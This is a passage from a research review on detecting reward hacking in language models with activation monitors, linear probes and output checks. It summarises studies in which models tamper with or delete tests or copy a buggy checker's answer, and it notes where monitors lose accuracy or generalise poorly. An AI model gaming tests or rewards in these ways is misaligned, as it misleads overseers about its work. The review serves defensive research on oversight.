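| Wilhelm and colleagues | Answers from models fine-tuned on hacking or on ordinary instructions | Models fine-tuned on 5–100% hacking examples | F1 of 0.76–0.96 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Programs from a model told that shortcuts are allowed | New problems with the same kinds of prompt | AUC of 0.987 from activations; 0.997 with features of the final files |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Text by another model, processed by the policy before reinforcement learning | Hacking after reinforcement learning | AUC of 0.995 for single tokens; every hacked answer flagged, with 14 false alarms among 553 answers |
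| *linear probes add little* | Hacked and honest answers from the trained policy | New prompts for the same policy | AUC of 0.998 |

Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor for hacking uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a learned list. A linear classifier then estimates the probability of hacking at each token, and the monitor averages these estimates over the answer and several layers. They trained the monitor on two versions of each model, one fine-tuned only on hacking examples and one only on ordinary instructions. When they tested it on other versions, its scores rose with the share of hacking examples in the fine-tuning data.

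The training labels are a weakness because they record which version wrote an answer, not whether the answer was a hack. An honest answer from the hacking version still counts as a hack, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the style of the fine-tuning data. Wilhelm and colleagues did, however, calculate the F1 scores by comparing its decisions with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. They also report a perfect F1 for models trained without hacking examples, but this is hard to interpret because those models should produce hardly any hacks to detect.

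This monitor warns earlier in some models than in others. In Llama, the signal was strong at the start of the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. An alarm rule tuned on the first part of Llama's answers might therefore miss much of the signal in Qwen.

### Labels and cheap checks

Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. In some, the model could edit the tests, and in others it could edit only its solution. They distinguished attempted shortcuts from successful ones, so a model that deletes a failing test but then fails another has attempted a shortcut, even though it gained nothing.

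Among the test examples with editable tests, only 333 of 2,478 attempted shortcuts succeeded. Monitors trained only on successes treated all failed attempts as honest, and their AUC for detecting attempts was between 0.13 and 0.65. Most of them gave honest programs higher suspicion scores than attempted shortcuts. Training on all attempts raised the AUC to between 0.96 and 1.00. During reinforcement learning, a monitor trained only on successes could therefore miss a policy that is still learning how to hack.

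The monitor also works before the program is complete, with an AUC of 0.949 when three quarters of the final turn had been written. Jiang and colleagues measured the fraction afterwards, so the result doesn't show whether the warning comes before the shortcut.

A simple classifier that used only the final files reached an AUC of 0.985 in the same evaluation, almost as high as the 0.987 from activations, so the high AUC doesn't show that reading activations was necessary. The file classifier did slightly better when the model could edit the tests, while activations did better when the model couldn't. Combining the two methods caught 99% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 1% of honest programs.

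*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found that a probe, a simple linear classifier on the model's activations, detected reward hacking no better than a direct check of the answer. The experimenter put a bug in the arithmetic checker so that it also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus, and showed that wrong number in the prompt. Within about five training steps, the model copied the number every time. The probe detected the copying with an AUC of 0.998, but checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt was right 100% of the time. Before the model had written anything, the probe's AUC was only 0.565, so it gave almost no advance warning.

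The experimenter then required the model to show several lines of working, to make the hack harder to spot, but the model learned to solve the problems without the hack. This was a single run of a very small model, but it suggests that the hacks that appear most readily in small experiments may also be the ones that simple checks can catch, which would make it harder to test activation monitors.

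An alarm's usefulness also depends on how common hacking is. Without encouragement to take shortcuts, Jiang and colleagues' model took them in only 0.9% of attempts. If the combined monitor kept its 99% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate under those conditions, then in 100,000 attempts it would catch 891 of the 900 shortcuts but also flag 991 honest programs, so more than half of its alarms would be false. If 20% of attempts were shortcuts, about 96% of its alarms would be correct.

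### From constructed examples to hacking learned in training

Developers would like to have a working monitor before the policy learns to hack, when there are no real examples to train the monitor on. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether this is possible using GPT-OSS-20B and a version of it that Golechha and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning. The original model almost never hacked its programming tests, but the trained version often did.

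Another language model wrote examples of exploiting the tests, considering an exploit but rejecting it, and solving the problem without considering one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fed these examples through the original model and trained the monitor on its hidden states. The monitor compresses everything up to the current token into a short vector, learns to predict the next such vector, and estimates whether the current passage is part of a hack. The researchers then froze the monitor and applied it to answers from the later model.

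The later model had different weights and wrote its own text, but the monitor still flagged every answer labelled as hacked. It was also more accurate than a simple linear probe trained on the same texts. Some of its 14 false alarms may not have been mistakes, because an AI judge also found passages related to hacking in ten of those answers. One of these answers contained a plan for an exploit but ended before the model submitted any code.

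In a separate analysis, the policy's internal states began to resemble those associated with hacking before the first passage labelled as a hack. This was an average over many answers, so the early warning may not appear in every one.

The test favoured the monitor in some ways. It used one pair of models, and the researchers knew in advance which kinds of exploit to include. The token-level result also leaves out some ambiguous passages, such as those in which a model only considers an exploit. A developer who didn't anticipate the flaw in the reward would have to rely on the monitor generalising to other kinds of exploit.

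Jiang and colleagues' results give reason for caution about how well monitors work outside the conditions they were trained on. When some kinds of shortcut were left out of training, the monitors' AUC was still about 0.99 for detecting new shortcuts in the solution, but only 0.76–0.82 for detecting tampering with the tests. In a different programming environment, one way of combining the token scores reached 0.917, while the way that had done best in the original environment fell to 0.634.

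Detecting reward hacking is more complicated in agents than in single answers. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on examples of hacking in a simulated household and a simulated shop. Their tendency to hack carried over to these settings, especially when the environment offered an easy way to earn reward without doing the task. The study's monitor therefore combines activations with the model's uncertainty and the choices available to it. According to the abstract, activation dynamics alone are not enough to prevent such behaviour.

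A monitor can also stop working because the policy's features have changed. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts likely to lead to a refusal. Fine-tuning the models lowered the AUC of the unchanged probes by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, while storing the weights at lower precision did so in only 1–3%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for refusals were the least.

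Probes retrained on the new activations recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information had usually survived the updates. Aligning the new activations with the old ones, without labels, repaired all 111 cases in which Duan tested a repair. The updates didn't include reinforcement learning, and none of the probes was designed to detect reward hacking, so the failure rates may not apply in those settings.

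Given Duan's results, a frozen monitor that still works after reinforcement learning suggests that the features it reads have stayed roughly where they were. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor is therefore evidence that a policy can behave badly while its features stay largely intact, as in Wu and Tang's experiment. If a frozen monitor stops flagging answers, the policy may have stopped hacking or its features may have moved. Testing the monitor on answers already known to be hacked can show which happened.

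### A monitoring procedure for one training run

The following procedure combines methods from these studies. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Record a baseline before training. Collect a fixed set of texts that includes correct, wrong and hacked answers, and save the starting model's hidden states for them. Compute effective rank with one stated formula, CKA, pre-activation norms and, for ReLU networks, dead units. Train a classifier to tell correct answers from wrong ones using the hidden states. If there is an activation monitor or InfoRM, measure its false-alarm rate on fresh answers from the starting model.

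2. Run a control with the most accurate rewards available and otherwise identical settings. For a programming task, this could mean closing known loopholes and adding hidden tests. If accurate scores are expensive, a shorter run on some of the prompts will still show how much ordinary training moves the features. Use at least three random seeds, to see how much the measurements vary by chance.

3. Estimate values independently of the critic. At regular checkpoints, stop a sample of answers partway through and let the policy finish each one many times. Score the completed answers twice, once with the training reward and once with a separate test or careful human judgement.

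4. Repeat the feature measurements on the fixed texts. Retrain the classifier on the current hidden states, and check whether any frozen monitor still recognises the known hacks.

The two scores in step 3 help distinguish errors in the value network from errors in the reward. Suppose all scores run from 0 to 1. If the value network predicts 0.7 but the continuations average 0.4 on both scores, the value network is wrong. If it predicts 0.9 and the continuations average 0.9 on the training reward but 0.3 on the separate test, the value network is accurate and the reward is wrong. GRPO has no value network, so only the two scores need to be compared.

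With 64 continuations and scores of 0 or 1, the standard error of each estimate is at most √(0.25/64), or about 0.06. That is too large to measure small changes within one answer. But averaging over 200 answers to different prompts reduces the sampling error from the continuations to below 0.01, which is small enough to detect a general bias.

The classifier in step 4 is the most direct measure of damage, because it tests for information the task needs. The other feature measures can show when to look more closely. Together with the independent scores, it suggests the following responses:

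| Are the critic's scores accurate? | Can the classifier still separate correct from wrong answers? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, as well as before | Continue |
| No | Yes, as well as before | Correct the scorer and resume from a checkpoint before the error grew |
| Yes or no | Worse, by a similar amount in the control | Suspect the training procedure; try a lower learning rate, fewer passes over each batch or a penalty on feature changes |
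| No | Worse than in the control | Return to an earlier checkpoint, correct the scorer and see whether the damage recurs |
| Yes | Worse than in the control | Repeat the measurements and look for scoring errors outside the sample |

Correcting only the scorer, as in the fourth row, is also an experiment. If the damage then stops, that is good evidence that the scorer's errors caused it.

A decision rule has to allow for the number of tests. With five feature measures, 50 checkpoints and a 1% false-alarm rate per test, a healthy run would produce 2.5 false alarms on average. Requiring the same measure to exceed its limit at two checkpoints in a row would reduce the average to about 0.02 if the alarms were independent. The actual average would be higher because neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the limits should be based on the variation between control runs.

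Checks also need to be frequent. In Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Steering RL Training* (2025), a Qwen model started hacking within about 80–100 steps in every observed run, and the arithmetic model took only about five. Simple output checks and frozen monitors use little enough compute to run at almost every step. The repeated continuations use much more, since 200 answers with 64 continuations each require 12,800 completions. A developer might therefore run them every 50 steps and whenever one of the other checks flags a problem.

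The procedure can be no more reliable than its independent scores. For programming, these can come from hidden tests. For advice or essays, a developer would need careful judges who didn't provide the reward model's training data. If those judges also overrate a confident tone, their scores will agree with the reward model's and the procedure will miss the error.
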